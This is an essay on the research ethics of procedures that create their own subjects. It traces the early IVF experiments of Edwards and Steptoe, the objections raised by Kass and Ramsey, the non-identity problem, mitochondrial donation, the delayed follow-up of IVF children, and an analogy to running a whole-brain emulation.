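# IVF and mitochondrial donation as precedents for research that creates its own subject

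## Research in which the procedure brings its subject into existence

In vitro fertilisation (IVF) is a way of conceiving a child by fertilising eggs in a laboratory and placing an embryo in the womb. Mitochondrial donation, a later method that builds on IVF, moves the parents' nuclear DNA into a donor's egg or fertilised egg so that the child does not inherit a disease of the mother's mitochondria. Both began as experiments that put at risk a person who would exist only if the experiment worked. This person, the future child, bears the risks of assisted conception without having agreed to them.

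A drug trial recruits people who are alive whether or not they take part. The first attempt at IVF could recruit the parents but not the child, who did not yet exist. A first attempt to run a whole-brain emulation, a computer model of one particular human brain, might be similar, since starting the model could create the subject whom a faulty model would hurt.

Most research on embryos does not belong in this class. Savulescu, Labude and colleagues (2022), in *Two kinds of embryo research*, separate work on embryos that will foreseeably become a person from work on embryos that will not, such as surplus embryos a couple has decided not to use. They argue that an embryo due to be transferred to the womb should be treated as if it were already a person, so an experimental change to it needs the same scrutiny as the same change to an infant. Eggs and sperm raise the same issues if a clinic might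 use them to make such an embryo. The distinction relies on the view that nobody is a person before birth. Someone who thinks personhood begins at fertilisation will count the discarded embryo as a victim too, and will reject a lighter review for research on it.

### IVF, mitochondrial donation and brain emulation

An IVF cycle starts with drugs that make the ovaries ripen several eggs. According to *Information for the public*, a guide from NICE, the body that advises the health service in England, the woman then has an injection that relieves pain and makes her sleepy, and a doctor collects the eggs with an ultrasound-guided needle passed through the vagina. Laboratory staff put the eggs together with sperm. If the sperm are few or poor, they may instead inject one sperm into the egg, a form of IVF called intracytoplasmic sperm injection (ICSI). According to Fertility Network UK's *Outline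 of a typical IVF cycle*, fertilisation takes about eighteen hours and the embryo begins to divide some twelve hours later. Two to three days after collection it usually has four to eight cells, and staff can keep it growing for up to six days. They choose the healthiest embryos for transfer to the womb and can freeze good spare ones. While an embryo is in the dish, people can test it, alter it, or choose between it and others.

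Mitochondria produce most of a cell's energy and have their own small genome, mitochondrial DNA (mtDNA), which a child inherits only from its mother. Harmful variants in mtDNA cause diseases that can appear at any age, often affect several organs and usually get worse. Doctors can treat the symptoms but not the cause. In *Scientific and Ethical Issues in Mitochondrial Donation*, Craven, Murphy and colleagues (2018), members of the Newcastle University group that developed the technique for human use, report that a human cell can contain from 100 to more than 100,000 copies of mtDNA. When every copy carries the variant, the person is homoplasmic. When only some do, symptoms appear only if the share of copies with the variant, called heteroplasmy, exceeds a threshold. This share can change sharply between generations because, as a woman's eggs develop, her mtDNA passes through a "bottleneck"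 that shifts the share at random. A woman with a low share and no symptoms can therefore have a severely ill child.

Some of these women can use preimplantation genetic testing (PGT), in which a clinic tests IVF embryos and transfers only those with little or none of the harmful variant. PGT cannot help a homoplasmic woman, because all her embryos inherit the variant. McFarland, Hyslop and colleagues (2025), in *Mitochondrial Donation within a Reproductive Care Pathway for mtDNA Disease*, also rule it out for women with high heteroplasmy. Women in either group can still avoid having a sick child by using a donor's egg, adopting or having no children. The narrower benefit of mitochondrial donation is that they can have a child who is genetically their own and has a much lower risk of the disease.

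Mitochondrial donation has two versions. In maternal spindle transfer, the laboratory removes the nuclear DNA from a donor's egg, replaces it with the mother's, and then fertilises the egg. In pronuclear transfer, it fertilises both eggs first and then moves the parents' nuclear DNA from the mother's egg to the donor's. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility treatment and embryo research in the UK, states on its patient page *Mitochondrial donation treatment* that the donor contributes less than 1% of the child's genes. For that reason, the donor has no legal rights over the child. According to Craven and colleagues, the press phrase "three parent baby" has led to misconceptions about the technique. The method does not guarantee a healthy child, because a little of the mother's mtDNA travels with the nucleus (carryover) and can later increase in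 the embryo or child (reversion). The Newcastle laboratory saw such increases in a few of the stem cell lines it grew from embryos after pronuclear transfer, and concluded that the technique can reduce the risk of disease without eliminating it.

A whole-brain emulation would reproduce one brain's structure and working closely enough to behave as that brain would. Linssen and Koene (2025), in *Functional Tests Guide Complex “Fidelity” Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation*, distinguish it from a model that merely matches outward behaviour. Their comparison is with weather forecasting: one program extrapolates from the temperatures of previous days, another computes the movement of the air, and only the second resembles an emulation. The most foreseeable route has three stages:

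- **Scan.** High-resolution microscopes image the brain tissue of the source person, the human being whose brain is to be emulated.
- **Reconstruct.** Software traces the individual neurons and their connections through the images and assembles them in three dimensions. The result is anatomy and does not yet do anything. Researchers must still work out how each cell behaves, from its form or from further scans, and fit the model's parameters.
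- **Run.** A computer advances the state of the model in small steps of time. A run is one period in which someone starts the emulation and computes it forward.

Nobody has emulated a human brain, and nobody knows how much detail an emulation would need. A 2008 roadmap by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom listed eleven levels of detail, from single molecules up to one equation for a whole population of neurons. Linssen and Koene, who work at a foundation devoted to brain emulation, take its eventual success as an axiom and leave the objections to others. They also expect that a running emulation would have sensations and a sense of identity. If they are right, each run has a subject who could be harmed, though whether that subject is the source person or someone new is a separate dispute. Otherwise, a run endangers nobody.

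### What ordinary research ethics takes for granted

The rules for research on people assume that those people already exist. US federal regulations, as worded on Stanford's *Human Subject* page, define a human subject as "a living individual" about whom an investigator obtains information or biological samples. The protections follow from this assumption. Subjects learn what the study involves, consent or refuse, and may leave at any time. Someone compares the risks with the expected benefits. Subjects injured by the study can seek compensation for being worse off than before.

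A patient usually runs the risk of a treatment and stands to gain from it, while a research volunteer may run a risk mainly for the good of others, which is acceptable because the volunteer agreed. In the National Academies' *Mitochondrial Replacement Techniques* (2016), a US expert committee found that mitochondrial donation, which it called mitochondrial replacement, fits neither pattern. The committee reasoned that the child "would not exist but for" the procedure and so could not consent to it. The benefits go instead to the parents, who gain a genetically related child, and to the population, which has somewhat fewer people with the disease.

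| Ordinary research assumes that the subject… | When the procedure creates the subject |
|---|---|
| exists before the study | Fails. |
| can consent or refuse | Fails for the procedure. Parents decide; the child can later agree to follow-up or refuse it. |
| can compare the risk with life outside the study | Fails. Outside the study this child has no life. |
| can withdraw | Fails for the procedure, which nobody can undo. Holds for follow-up. |
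| can claim compensation for injury | In doubt, because the claim needs a "better off" to compare with. |

Parents routinely consent to research on their living children, but parental consent does not fill the gap in the second row, because here the parents are also the people who gain most. The National Academies committee accepted that parents would "in essence" be consenting for the future child. It held that this could not fully protect the child, and therefore made reducing harm to the child the first consideration in judging any trial. It did not require zero risk. Parents already expose children to some danger with no benefit to the child when they take them along in the car to run errands.

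Comparing risk with benefit is also difficult in practice. Trials normally isolate the effect of a treatment by giving some subjects a sham version. For mitochondrial donation, a true sham would move the mother's nuclear DNA into another of her own eggs, which would have the same faulty mitochondria. The committee called this unethical because the child would bear the risks of the manipulation without any possible benefit. Investigators would have to judge safety by following small numbers of children for a long time, perhaps decades, and any of the children could withdraw.

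Compensation is the hardest issue to settle, because a negligence claim depends on whether the defendant left the claimant worse off. A child who owes its existence to the act it complains of seems not to have been made worse off by it. The same puzzle arises outside the law.

### The non-identity problem

*The Non-Identity Problem* (Purves 2014) introduces the problem with the story of Wilma, whose doctor tells her that if she conceives now the child will be incurably blind, but that if she takes a pill every day for two months and then conceives, the child will be able to see. Wilma does not want to wait, and has a blind daughter, Pebbles. Most people who hear the story think Wilma did something wrong. The natural explanation, that she harmed Pebbles, is hard to defend because the sighted child would have come from a different egg and sperm and would have been somebody else.

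Parfit's "The Non-Identity Problem", in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), gave the puzzle its name. Parfit started from the biological claim that anyone whose parents had not conceived them within a month of the actual date would never have existed.

1. An act wrongs a person only if it makes that person worse off than they would otherwise have been.
2. A person with a life worth living, meaning a life whose goods outweigh its harms for the one who lives it, is not worse off than if they had never existed.
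3. Without the act, this person would never have existed.

Together these premises imply that Wilma did not wrong Pebbles, whose life is worth living, and so they cast doubt on the conclusion that nearly everyone had drawn. Some versions of the argument go further. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* starts from the premise that an act can be wrong only if it is worse for somebody, which implies that Wilma did nothing wrong at all. Philosophers have attacked each of the premises, most often that one, and a few accept the result.

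Assisted conception easily meets the third premise. The encyclopedia gives using IVF instead of intercourse as an example of a change that very probably produces a different child. A couple who cannot conceive without help will usually have no child if they don't use IVF. A carrier of mtDNA disease who declines mitochondrial donation may have a child through egg donation or adoption, but it will not be the child the procedure would have produced.

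The premise applies to the decision to attempt a conception, but not to everything a clinic does afterwards. Parfit imagines someone who leaves broken glass in a wood, where it cuts a child a hundred years later. The child would have walked there anyway, so the careless person plainly harmed the child. An embryologist who contaminates the dish of an embryo about to be transferred to the womb does the same kind of harm, because that embryo could have become the same child unhurt. A parent's choice to use an untried method is closer to Wilma's choice.

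### Three questions for every case

If the three premises hold, a child damaged by the method itself may have no complaint against the people who used it, provided the child's life is worth living. This condition matters most in a first attempt, when nobody knows how bad the damage could be.

A second question is who monitors the child afterwards. The child cannot withdraw from the procedure, and some effects may take decades to appear, so its protection depends on long-term follow-up, which requires the family's cooperation. In the UK, the clinic asks parents after mitochondrial donation for permission to check on the child's health and development, and the HFEA tells them they can refuse.

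Savulescu and colleagues describe several layers of judgement about whether an attempt may proceed, made first by the researchers, then by an ethics committee, and finally by the prospective parents. Because the researchers and the parents both want the attempt to go ahead, an outside body has to represent the child's interests. In the UK, the HFEA does this for mitochondrial donation and must approve each patient's treatment individually. IVF began without such an authority. Craven and colleagues recount that the need to regulate the use of human embryos became apparent after the first IVF baby was born.

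## The first IVF births and the charge of experimenting on future children

Nobody licensed the experiments that led to the first IVF birth. Robert Edwards, a biologist at Cambridge, Patrick Steptoe, a gynaecologist in Oldham, near Manchester, and Jean Purdy, a nurse and laboratory technician, carried them out together. In 1969 they reported fertilising human eggs in a dish, and in December 1971 they began placing embryos in the wombs of infertile women. Lesley Brown gave birth to Louise, the first IVF child, on 25 July 1978. By late January 1979 Edwards and Steptoe had announced a second healthy child, a boy.

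Edwards originally wanted living human eggs so that he could look for chromosome errors. According to *Robert Edwards* (Johnson, 2011), he suspected that disorders such as Down syndrome begin when an egg sorts its chromosomes wrongly as it ripens. Some of the gynaecologists he asked for help thought his plans "preposterous", Edwards (2001) recalled, but one, Molly Rose, agreed to send him ovarian tissue. Steptoe, whom he met in 1968, had a long-standing interest in infertility and had pioneered laparoscopy in Britain, a form of surgery done through small cuts with the help of a lighted tube. Laparoscopy allowed him to take nearly ripe eggs from the ovaries of women whose Fallopian tubes were blocked.

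### What animal experiments had shown by 1971

In 1959 M. C. Chang, working in Massachusetts, achieved the first convincing case of IVF in a mammal. He fertilised rabbit eggs in the laboratory and transferred the embryos to another rabbit, which gave birth. Earlier claims had been doubted, partly because rough handling can make an egg start dividing without sperm. Chang used sperm from males with traits that the egg donor lacked, and found those traits in the young.

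Johnson's *A short history of IVF* describes IVF research in other species. Researchers fertilised hamster eggs in 1963 but could not grow them past two cells. In 1968 David Whittingham fertilised mouse eggs, transferred them at the two-cell stage and obtained living fetuses late in pregnancy. Biologists also knew by then that mouse embryos conceived naturally could spend days in a dish and still become healthy mice.

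There was almost no evidence on IVF in monkeys and apes. The fullest contemporary review is the Ethics Advisory Board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979), written by a panel of doctors, scientists, lawyers and ethicists for the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW). The earliest successful fertilisation of a monkey's egg it lists was in a squirrel monkey in 1973. A baboon embryo transfer succeeded in 1976, but that embryo was conceived in the mother's body. So when Steptoe and Edwards made their first transfers, nobody had shown that a primate conceived in a dish could survive, let alone grow up normally.

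*Species Choice and Model Use*, a history of research on human development, attributes this order of events to failures in livestock and primates, pressure from infertility and genetic disease, and some technical advantages of working on humans. Animal results could also mislead researchers. A human egg takes about 36 hours to ripen after the hormonal signal and a mouse egg about 12, but an early report wrongly put the human figure close to the mouse's. In most species that researchers had tried, embryos grown from a single cell stopped developing at a characteristic stage, but human embryos turned out not to.

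Even by 1978, there was little animal evidence on IVF. Benjamin Brackett, a veterinary scientist, counted fewer than 200 rabbits born after IVF, about as many mice, and fewer than 50 rats. Three of the published studies, two on rabbits and one on rats, reported abnormal young, for unknown reasons. Chang thought the laboratory procedure was probably not the cause of the high rate of abnormalities in one rat experiment.

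### From 282 women to two births

A treatment cycle at Oldham usually began with hormone injections that made several eggs ripen at once. Another hormone started the last stage of ripening, and Steptoe operated about 30 hours later, before the ovary could release the eggs. He punctured each follicle, the fluid-filled sac that holds an egg, and drew out its contents by gentle suction. Edwards and Purdy added sperm and grew any embryos in culture. The team returned the embryos to the womb, usually when they had eight to sixteen cells.

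For years every transfer failed. The team did not know whether the embryos could develop further, and others doubted it too. The tribute *Sir Robert Edwards (1925–2013)* includes a recollection of a 1974 congress where Edwards showed photographs of his embryos and an eminent Cambridge professor remarked on the way out that they were all dead. Edwards also suspected that the hormones used to ripen the eggs were damaging the lining of the womb, and he tried one supplementary drug after another. A pregnancy began in 1975, but outside the womb, where it could not continue. Late in 1977 the team stopped using the hormones and waited for the single egg that each woman would have released naturally. They tested urine every three hours to detect the hormone surge that comes before ovulation. Both children were conceived this way.

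Elder and Johnson, in *The Oldham Notebooks*, reconstructed the numbers for 1969 to 1978:

| Stage | Number recorded |
|---|---|
| Women | at least 282 |
| Cycles planned for egg collection | 495 |
| Cycles that reached egg collection | 457 |
| Collections with a recorded outcome | 436 |
| Collections that yielded eggs | 388 |
| Cycles in which staff added sperm | 331 |
| Cycles with embryos | at least 167 |
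| Embryo transfers attempted | 112 |
| Possible pregnancies too early to confirm | up to 11 |
| Clinical pregnancies | 5 |
| Live births | 2 |

That is one child for every 56 transfers, and for about every 228 operations. The physical burden fell on the women, at least 280 of whom had no child from the programme. The figures available at the time were more favourable. The Ethics Advisory Board relied on published papers and on a talk that Edwards and Steptoe gave in London in January 1979, and recorded four pregnancies from 32 transfers. Those 32 appear to cover only the last phase, after the team had stopped using the hormones.

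People who believe that an embryo is already a person will judge the loss of embryos differently. Andre Hellegers and Richard McCormick wrote after Louise Brown's birth that Edwards and Steptoe had lost about 200 transferred embryos before it. They argued that when the value of early life is in doubt, life should get the benefit of the doubt. George Lobo, a moral theologian, thought such losses acceptable, since about half of all naturally conceived embryos die in the first two weeks. Someone who agrees with Lobo can still worry about the children who were to be born.

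### Why the Medical Research Council refused, and why it changed its mind

In February 1971 Edwards and Steptoe asked the Medical Research Council (MRC), the main funder of medical research in Britain, for long-term support. *The politics of human embryo research and the motivation to achieve PGD* quotes the application's two clinical aims, which were to relieve some infertility and eventually to find a means of "averting the birth of children with certain inherited disorders".

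Johnson, Franklin and colleagues (2010), in *Why the Medical Research Council refused Robert Edwards and Patrick Steptoe support*, used archives to trace how the MRC reached its decision. They found that the pair had more early support than the popular story of two lone mavericks suggests. The MRC had first offered them posts at its new Clinical Research Centre in London, with staffed laboratories and twenty research beds. Edwards preferred to stay in Cambridge, so they had to compete for a grant. Cambridge had no academic department of obstetrics, and the applicants wanted to treat patients in a large house near the laboratories. Some clinical referees thought this unsafe for the women.

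The scientific referees feared that embryos created in a dish might be abnormal and lead to deformed babies, and they wanted experiments on primates first. All but one thought limiting fertility was far more important than relieving infertility, at a time when government policy was to restrain population growth. Edwards wrote in *Nature* that year that such comments were "highly unjust" to infertile couples. Only one referee raised the moral status of the embryo. Several objected to how often Edwards and Steptoe talked to the press.

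The referees also regarded embryo transfer as purely experimental, not as a possible treatment, and so they held it to a high standard of safety. Much of the later dispute depends on whether transfer is classed as a treatment or an experiment. If it is a treatment, the patient is an infertile woman who accepts some risk for her own benefit, and a doctor may reasonably offer her something untried. Anyone who calls it an experiment has to say who its subjects are, and it is then hard to leave out the child.

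The MRC turned the application down. Edwards and Steptoe went on with private money, and in 1974 the MRC's secretary confirmed the refusal as policy. The MRC reversed that policy in its annual report for 1978/79 and was now willing to pay for research to make this "experimental therapy" safe. Historians writing for the Progress Educational Trust, a British charity concerned with fertility and genetics, call the evidence behind the reversal "surprisingly thin": seven pregnancies, two of which had produced healthy babies. The primate studies the referees requested had still not been done.

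### What the team told its patients

Edwards answered worries about consent by describing the couples. He wrote that many of them were doctors or doctors' wives, scientists, solicitors or clerics, well able to judge a medical proposal. He believed the couples knew that the method might fail and that other women might eventually benefit instead. This was his general impression, and he had a strong interest in it being right.

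*The Oldham Notebooks*, a later archival study, is more careful. Its part on ethics draws on Edwards's letters to prospective patients, the minutes of the Oldham hospital's ethics committee, and interviews with a patient and colleagues. These sources suggest that patients were told honestly how small their chance of having a baby was, but the study concedes that decisive evidence of what happened in practice is not available.

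A couple would also have needed to know about the dangers to the child. The ethicist LeRoy Walters surveyed the literature on IVF up to August 1978 for the Ethics Advisory Board. His survey, in the appendix to the Board's report, lists what commentators thought doctors should disclose: alternatives such as surgery on the fallopian tubes, the likelihood of repeated operations, the low success rate, the probability that other couples would benefit first, whose eggs and sperm the laboratory would use, and what would happen to spare embryos. The risk of an abnormal child is not on the list, perhaps because the commentators took it for granted. Doctors could not have quantified that risk in any case, and several writers doubted that people so desperate for a child could consent freely.

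### The argument of Kass and Ramsey

Leon Kass, an American biologist and philosopher, published "Babies by Means of In Vitro Fertilization: Unethical Experiments on the Unborn?" in the *New England Journal of Medicine* on 18 November 1971, a few weeks before the first transfer at Oldham. Paul Ramsey, a theologian, followed in 1972 with a two-part article in the *Journal of the American Medical Association*, whose editors called for a moratorium. Both men had several objections to IVF. They thought that it turned procreation into manufacture and would lead to laboratory control of human reproduction. Their argument about the child does not depend on these other objections. Put together from both authors, it runs:

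1. An adult may accept a dangerous procedure for himself. A parent may accept one for a sick child, because the child stands to benefit.
2. IVF cannot benefit the future child in this way. Before the procedure there is no child, sick or well, to treat.
3. So neither of the usual justifications applies. Whoever goes ahead picks unknown hazards for someone and must, in Kass's words, "simultaneously choose to give him life in which to face them".
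4. Some of the hazards, above all damage to the child's intelligence, would show only in a human being. No quantity of animal work can exclude them.
5. The only way to learn whether IVF is safe is therefore to expose some children to the hazards before anybody knows.
6. Since that is wrong, nobody may make the first attempts, and without them nobody can ever show that IVF is safe.

The first three steps of Kass's argument concern authority, and the next two concern knowledge. Kass never compares the child's life with a better life that the same child might have had. Parfit's non-identity problem, posed thirteen years later, depends on the premise that an act wrongs a person only by making that person worse off. Kass objects instead that someone made a decision no one had the authority to make. Pointing out that the child would otherwise not exist is therefore an incomplete reply to Kass.

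Ramsey and Kass did not hold quite the same view. Ramsey held that unless every possibility of damage had "surely been foreclosed", doctors should not "manipulate a patient into being". According to *On In Vitro Fertilization* (2021), a summary by the anti-abortion group Americans United for Life, he told the Ethics Advisory Board that the United States should allow IVF "not now, not ever". Walters suspected that the size of the risk mattered less to Ramsey than enrolling someone in research from conception. Kass cared about the risk. In places he asked only for a moratorium until researchers could establish safety, which enough good experiments might do, but elsewhere he seemed to think that no experiment could. Looking back after Louise Brown's birth, Kass (1979) still summed up his earlier verdict as being that it would be foolish to acquire and use such powers.

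Walters also noticed the difficulty that Parfit would later make famous. The "unconceived" may mean people who will never exist, who face no risk, or people who will one day be conceived, who face many risks. Judging an IVF attempt by its effect on the child requires comparing never existing with being conceived, and Walters did not try to say how to do this. The same problem arose over compensation. An HEW task force had defined a research injury as harm beyond what the subject's existing illness and its usual treatment would have caused. That test makes no sense for someone who did not exist before the research, and Walters asked whether IVF children would therefore have to go without compensation.

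### Consent and ordinary parenthood

Edwards disputed the third step, pointing out that nobody consents to being conceived and that children conceived in the usual way cannot agree to the risks they will face. Joseph Fletcher, an ethicist who welcomed the new reproductive technology, made the same point. If a lack of consent were enough to condemn IVF, it would also condemn ordinary parenthood. This defeats Ramsey's strict version of the argument, but Kass could still reply that the risks of ordinary conception were familiar, while those of IVF had not been measured.

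Edwards added that Ramsey's principle would abolish medical care in pregnancy. A doctor could not prescribe a sleeping pill or perform a Caesarean, because either might disturb a fetus that had not agreed to it. These examples are weaker because the fetus already exists and the doctor is acting for its sake or its mother's. Walters looked for closer parallels, in which people begin a pregnancy under unfavourable conditions: a woman who takes fertility hormones, a woman over forty, a couple in abject poverty, a couple who both carry the gene for a serious disease. In each case the child may face a higher than average risk as part of coming into existence, and hardly anyone would forbid the couple to try. John Biggers, a physiologist who advised the Board, observed that some couples who receive genetic counselling go ahead despite a one-in-four chance of having a genetically abnormal child.

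Kass's case therefore rests on the risk being unknown. A couple who carry a disease gene know their odds of having an affected child, whereas in December 1971 Edwards could not have given his patients any odds of harm. But it is far from obvious that an unmeasured risk is always worse than a measured one. A couple might sensibly prefer a risk that animal work suggests is small to a known one-in-four chance of disease. The best reason for treating ignorance as a special wrong is that an unmeasured risk might include damage so severe that the child's life would not be worth living, and nobody could promise the first couples that it did not.

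Edwards thought the animal work had reduced this ignorance enough. He argued that early embryos are highly resistant to malformation, that doctors had introduced kidney transplants, vasectomy and the contraceptive pill without first requiring primate studies, and that waiting would deprive many couples of their only chance of having children. The first point had good support. The Board accepted that severe injury to an early embryo generally kills it rather than leaving a damaged survivor. The second point is weak, because transplant patients and women on the pill were existing adults who could accept the risk for themselves. The third is true, but the delay would have harmed the parents and not the child.

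### No riskier than natural conception

Fletcher thought that requiring a guarantee of no harm would stop all human research, because nobody can give one. Like the biologist Marc Lappé and the theologian Charles Curran, he proposed that IVF was acceptable if it was no riskier for the child than natural conception. By 1979 Kass was using this standard too, which was a large concession because it allowed that IVF could in principle become permissible.

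Applying the standard requires deciding which natural conceptions to count. James Schlesselman, a statistician who advised the Board, said that IVF should be compared with natural conception in women with the same history of infertility, whose children might have more problems than average for reasons unrelated to IVF. Biggers estimated from the animal studies that IVF might add three percentage points to the risk of abnormality, and thought that increase tolerable.

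Schlesselman also gave a reason to expect little or no excess. The body rejects between 99.3 and 99.5 per cent of embryos with chromosomal abnormalities early in pregnancy. If IVF produced more such embryos, fewer than one in ten of the extra ones would reach birth, and the main result would be more miscarriages. He acknowledged one gap in this argument, which was that nobody knew whether the medical treatment accompanying IVF would help abnormal embryos survive. A second gap is that the calculation covered only whole-chromosome errors, and the body might not reject embryos with subtler genetic faults.

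Doctors could also meet the standard by testing in pregnancy and offering abortion, which Edwards favoured. James Watson, who co-discovered the structure of DNA, went further and suggested, perhaps to provoke discussion, that the doctor should have the right to end the life of a grossly abnormal IVF baby. Such measures reduce the number of damaged children who are born or survive, but they do not protect any particular child from damage, and Ramsey regarded them as a further danger to that child.

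The standard does not answer Kass's fifth step. Nobody could know whether IVF was as safe as natural conception until children had been born through it. Doctors can use such a standard to decide when to stop, but it helps much less in deciding whether to start.

### Who has to prove what

The Board noticed that the two sides also applied different rules for the burden of proof. The reproductive biologist Roger Short treated IVF like a new drug, which its makers must show to be safe before anyone takes it. Edwards accepted that rule and argued that the animal results satisfied it. The philosopher Samuel Gorovitz compared IVF to new operations, which surgeons adopt without waiting for official proof. On this view, clinicians were free to try IVF unless its opponents could justify forbidding it.

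Gorovitz's comparison with surgery fits the woman, who has a condition, wants help, and can weigh an untried operation against her alternatives. Surgeons are free to try new operations largely because their patients are in that position, but the future child is not. Even if the comparison means that opponents must justify forbidding IVF, it does not answer Kass and Ramsey, who had already offered a justification.

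On the practical question of what to test beforehand, the Board's experts disagreed almost completely:

- Short wanted laboratory studies of human embryos that nobody would transfer. He thought it better to discover a high rate of abnormality in the test tube than in the patient. He opposed waiting for primate work because it would take years.
- Gene Sackett, who studied primate development, proposed a two-year trial in pigtail monkeys that would include tests of learning in the offspring. It was aimed at the very damage that Kass said animal work could not reveal.
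- Barton Childs replied that laboratory animals are too inbred to stand in for human beings.
- Biggers thought that no further studies were necessary.

Most of the experts wanted some additional study of risk, the Board concluded, but no particular study had majority support.

### The finding of 1979

HEW's 1973 draft policy would have required enough animal work, "including sub-human primates", to show that embryo transfer was safe, and recommended checking the next generation as well. The 1974 version asked only that reviewers consider safety as demonstrated in animal studies. The final 1975 regulations set no safety standard and only barred HEW from funding human IVF until an ethics board had reviewed the proposal. HEW did not appoint the Board until September 1977, so the rule worked as a moratorium for two years. When Louise Brown's birth made news, the Secretary of HEW asked the Board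 to consider IVF in general, not only the one application it had received, from Vanderbilt University. The Board held eleven public hearings and received more than 2,000 letters and other submissions.

In May 1979 the Ethics Advisory Board found research on human IVF "acceptable from an ethical standpoint", by which it meant "ethically defensible but still legitimately controverted" rather than clearly right. The Board required that the research aim mainly to establish the safety and effectiveness of embryo transfer, that the donors of eggs and sperm consent to the particular use, and that no embryo be kept in the laboratory beyond fourteen days. Only married couples could have embryos transferred, and the embryos had to come from their own eggs and sperm.

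One of the Board's conditions dealt directly with future children. If evidence began to show that IVF carried a higher risk of abnormal offspring than natural reproduction, researchers had to inform everyone concerned and the general public, but the condition did not require anyone to stop. The Board thereby changed the comparison with natural conception from a test that IVF had to pass beforehand into a reason to issue a warning afterwards.

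The Board acknowledged that it had no animal data clearly showing either an increase in abnormal embryos or the absence of one. Its experts agreed that there was too little controlled animal research on long-term effects. The Board recommended more, with primates, but was content for human trials to go on at the same time. Many women had told the Board that they would accept any risk to have a child of their own, and the members did not think that the department should interfere with such decisions. This deferred to the parents, but Kass had denied, in the third step of his argument, that parents have the authority to accept these risks for the child. The Board did not refute that step. It judged that reasonable people could disagree with it, and expected clinics to open whatever the government decided.

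It also proposed that US agencies collect results from IVF clinics around the world, and thought that federal money might help to shape good practice. Little federal money followed, but clinical IVF went ahead. The Institute of Medicine later set up a committee on the science behind assisted conception, amid concern that a policy that in effect barred federal funding for research on human embryos was holding back the science on which clinics relied.

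### What two healthy children could prove

By the time the Board reported, newspapers had announced a third birth, a girl in Calcutta, but nobody had published the details. All three children seemed healthy, and the MRC behaved as though this had answered Kass and Ramsey.

Two healthy births could show little about whether IVF raised the risk of birth defects. The Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972), which reprinted Kass's article, gives the share of American babies born with some defect as about 5 per cent. If IVF added no risk, the chance that the first two children would both be free of defects was 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90 per cent. If IVF doubled the rate to 10 per cent, the chance was still 81 per cent. Even a method that damaged half of all children would have produced two healthy ones a quarter of the time. Researchers would have needed to examine about 150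 to 200 children to have a good chance of detecting a doubling. They would have needed more to detect slight effects on intelligence, which do not show at birth.

The births were strong evidence that conception in a dish did not nearly always cause serious damage, since two healthy children in a row would then have been very unlikely. They also weakened Ramsey's expectation that the early work would produce deformed or intellectually disabled infants. They had no bearing on the first three steps of the argument, which concern what people may do to someone before the outcome is known, because a good outcome does not show that the risk was acceptable.

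Edwards was relying on more than luck, since he had good reasons to expect that early embryos would either die or develop normally. As far as anyone could estimate, the risks he accepted for the children were probably no worse than those many ordinary parents accept. Taken strictly, Kass and Ramsey's argument would forbid the first use of any new method of conception, however strong the evidence for it, and most people will think that goes too far.

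The narrower complaint that remains, which is closer to the MRC referees' than to Ramsey's, is that Edwards and Steptoe ran a risk that further research might have reduced. Sackett's monkey trial would have taken two years, and more than six passed between the first transfer and the first birth. But this complaint holds only if somebody could have made IVF work in monkeys during the 1970s. The Board found only a handful of reported successes at fertilisation and no births from them, and one of its own primate specialists warned of unidentified problems in keeping primate eggs and sperm alive in culture. Quite possibly, the team would have waited years without getting an answer.

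Once the first IVF children were born, researchers could collect evidence about them. The MRC had refused funding in 1971 partly because it feared for any children born through IVF. After changing its policy, it strongly supported research on IVF and human embryos, but Martin Johnson remarked in Medical Xpress' *Why the MRC didn't fund research that led to the birth* (2010) that "curiously" it did not support follow-up of IVF pregnancies.

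## What follow-up of IVF children has found, and how late it came

*Babies Conceived Through IVF May Carry a Hidden Signature in Their DNA* (Öz, 2026) puts the number of children born through assisted reproduction at more than 13 million. Research on their health started slowly. The Medical Research Council did not publish a national count of these births in Britain until 1990, when a working party reported on 1,581 babies. About a quarter of the deliveries were multiple births, and about a quarter were premature.

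Almost nobody had studied IVF children as adults by 2008, the year Louise Brown, the first IVF baby, turned thirty. Fisher, Hammarberg and colleagues searched for studies of IVF-conceived adolescents and young adults and found none (*Assessing the health and development of ART-conceived young adults*, 2008).

### Tracing families after twenty years

Fisher and colleagues wanted to know whether it was possible to follow up IVF children as adults. They worked from the records of the Royal Women's Hospital in Melbourne, where almost 200 children had been conceived through IVF by the end of 1987. The researchers could approach only the mothers, because they had been the clinic's patients. The women had no reason to expect a call two decades later.

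The ethics committee wanted the first contact to come from someone who had treated the women, because a stranger's call might cause distress. John McBain, a doctor who had worked at the clinic since 1980, made the calls. About half of the addresses in the records still matched the telephone directory. Researchers on another Australian study had traced 87 per cent of former patients after several decades by also using electoral rolls. McBain rang the women in alphabetical order to avoid choosing among them. All 13 women he reached agreed to receive information, and ten signed the consent form and gave interviews. They described 15 young adults conceived by IVF, nine of them twins or triplets.

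The mothers remembered the treatment, the births and even the age at which their daughters began to menstruate, often with details that confirmed the date. Future researchers would have to rely on such memories, because the state of Victoria had two fertility services but more than sixty maternity hospitals, and nobody could expect to collect all the birth records. The illnesses the mothers recalled were mostly ordinary. One daughter had had epilepsy, which her mother attributed to two blows to the head.

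Fisher and colleagues concluded that contacting families in this way was feasible and acceptable, but thirteen telephone calls are weak evidence for that. All the young people in the sample already knew that they were IVF children. One father said that he would not have filled in a survey before he and his wife told their daughter, when she turned 21, that they had used donor sperm. Studies that depend on volunteers will tend to miss families who keep such secrets.

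### ICSI and the Brussels programme

In 1992 Gianpiero Palermo and colleagues at the Dutch-speaking Free University of Brussels reported the first pregnancies from ICSI. They had been trying to place sperm just beneath the egg's outer coat, and sometimes accidentally pushed one into the egg itself. In ICSI an embryologist chose the sperm, which no longer had to get through the coat on its own.

The animal evidence was again thin. Researchers had produced a few rabbits and calves by injecting sperm into eggs, but nobody produced a mouse this way until 1995, when some ICSI children were already toddlers. More experiments on healthy animals could have shown whether the needle damages the egg, but not whether infertile men would pass on the genetic faults that had made them infertile.

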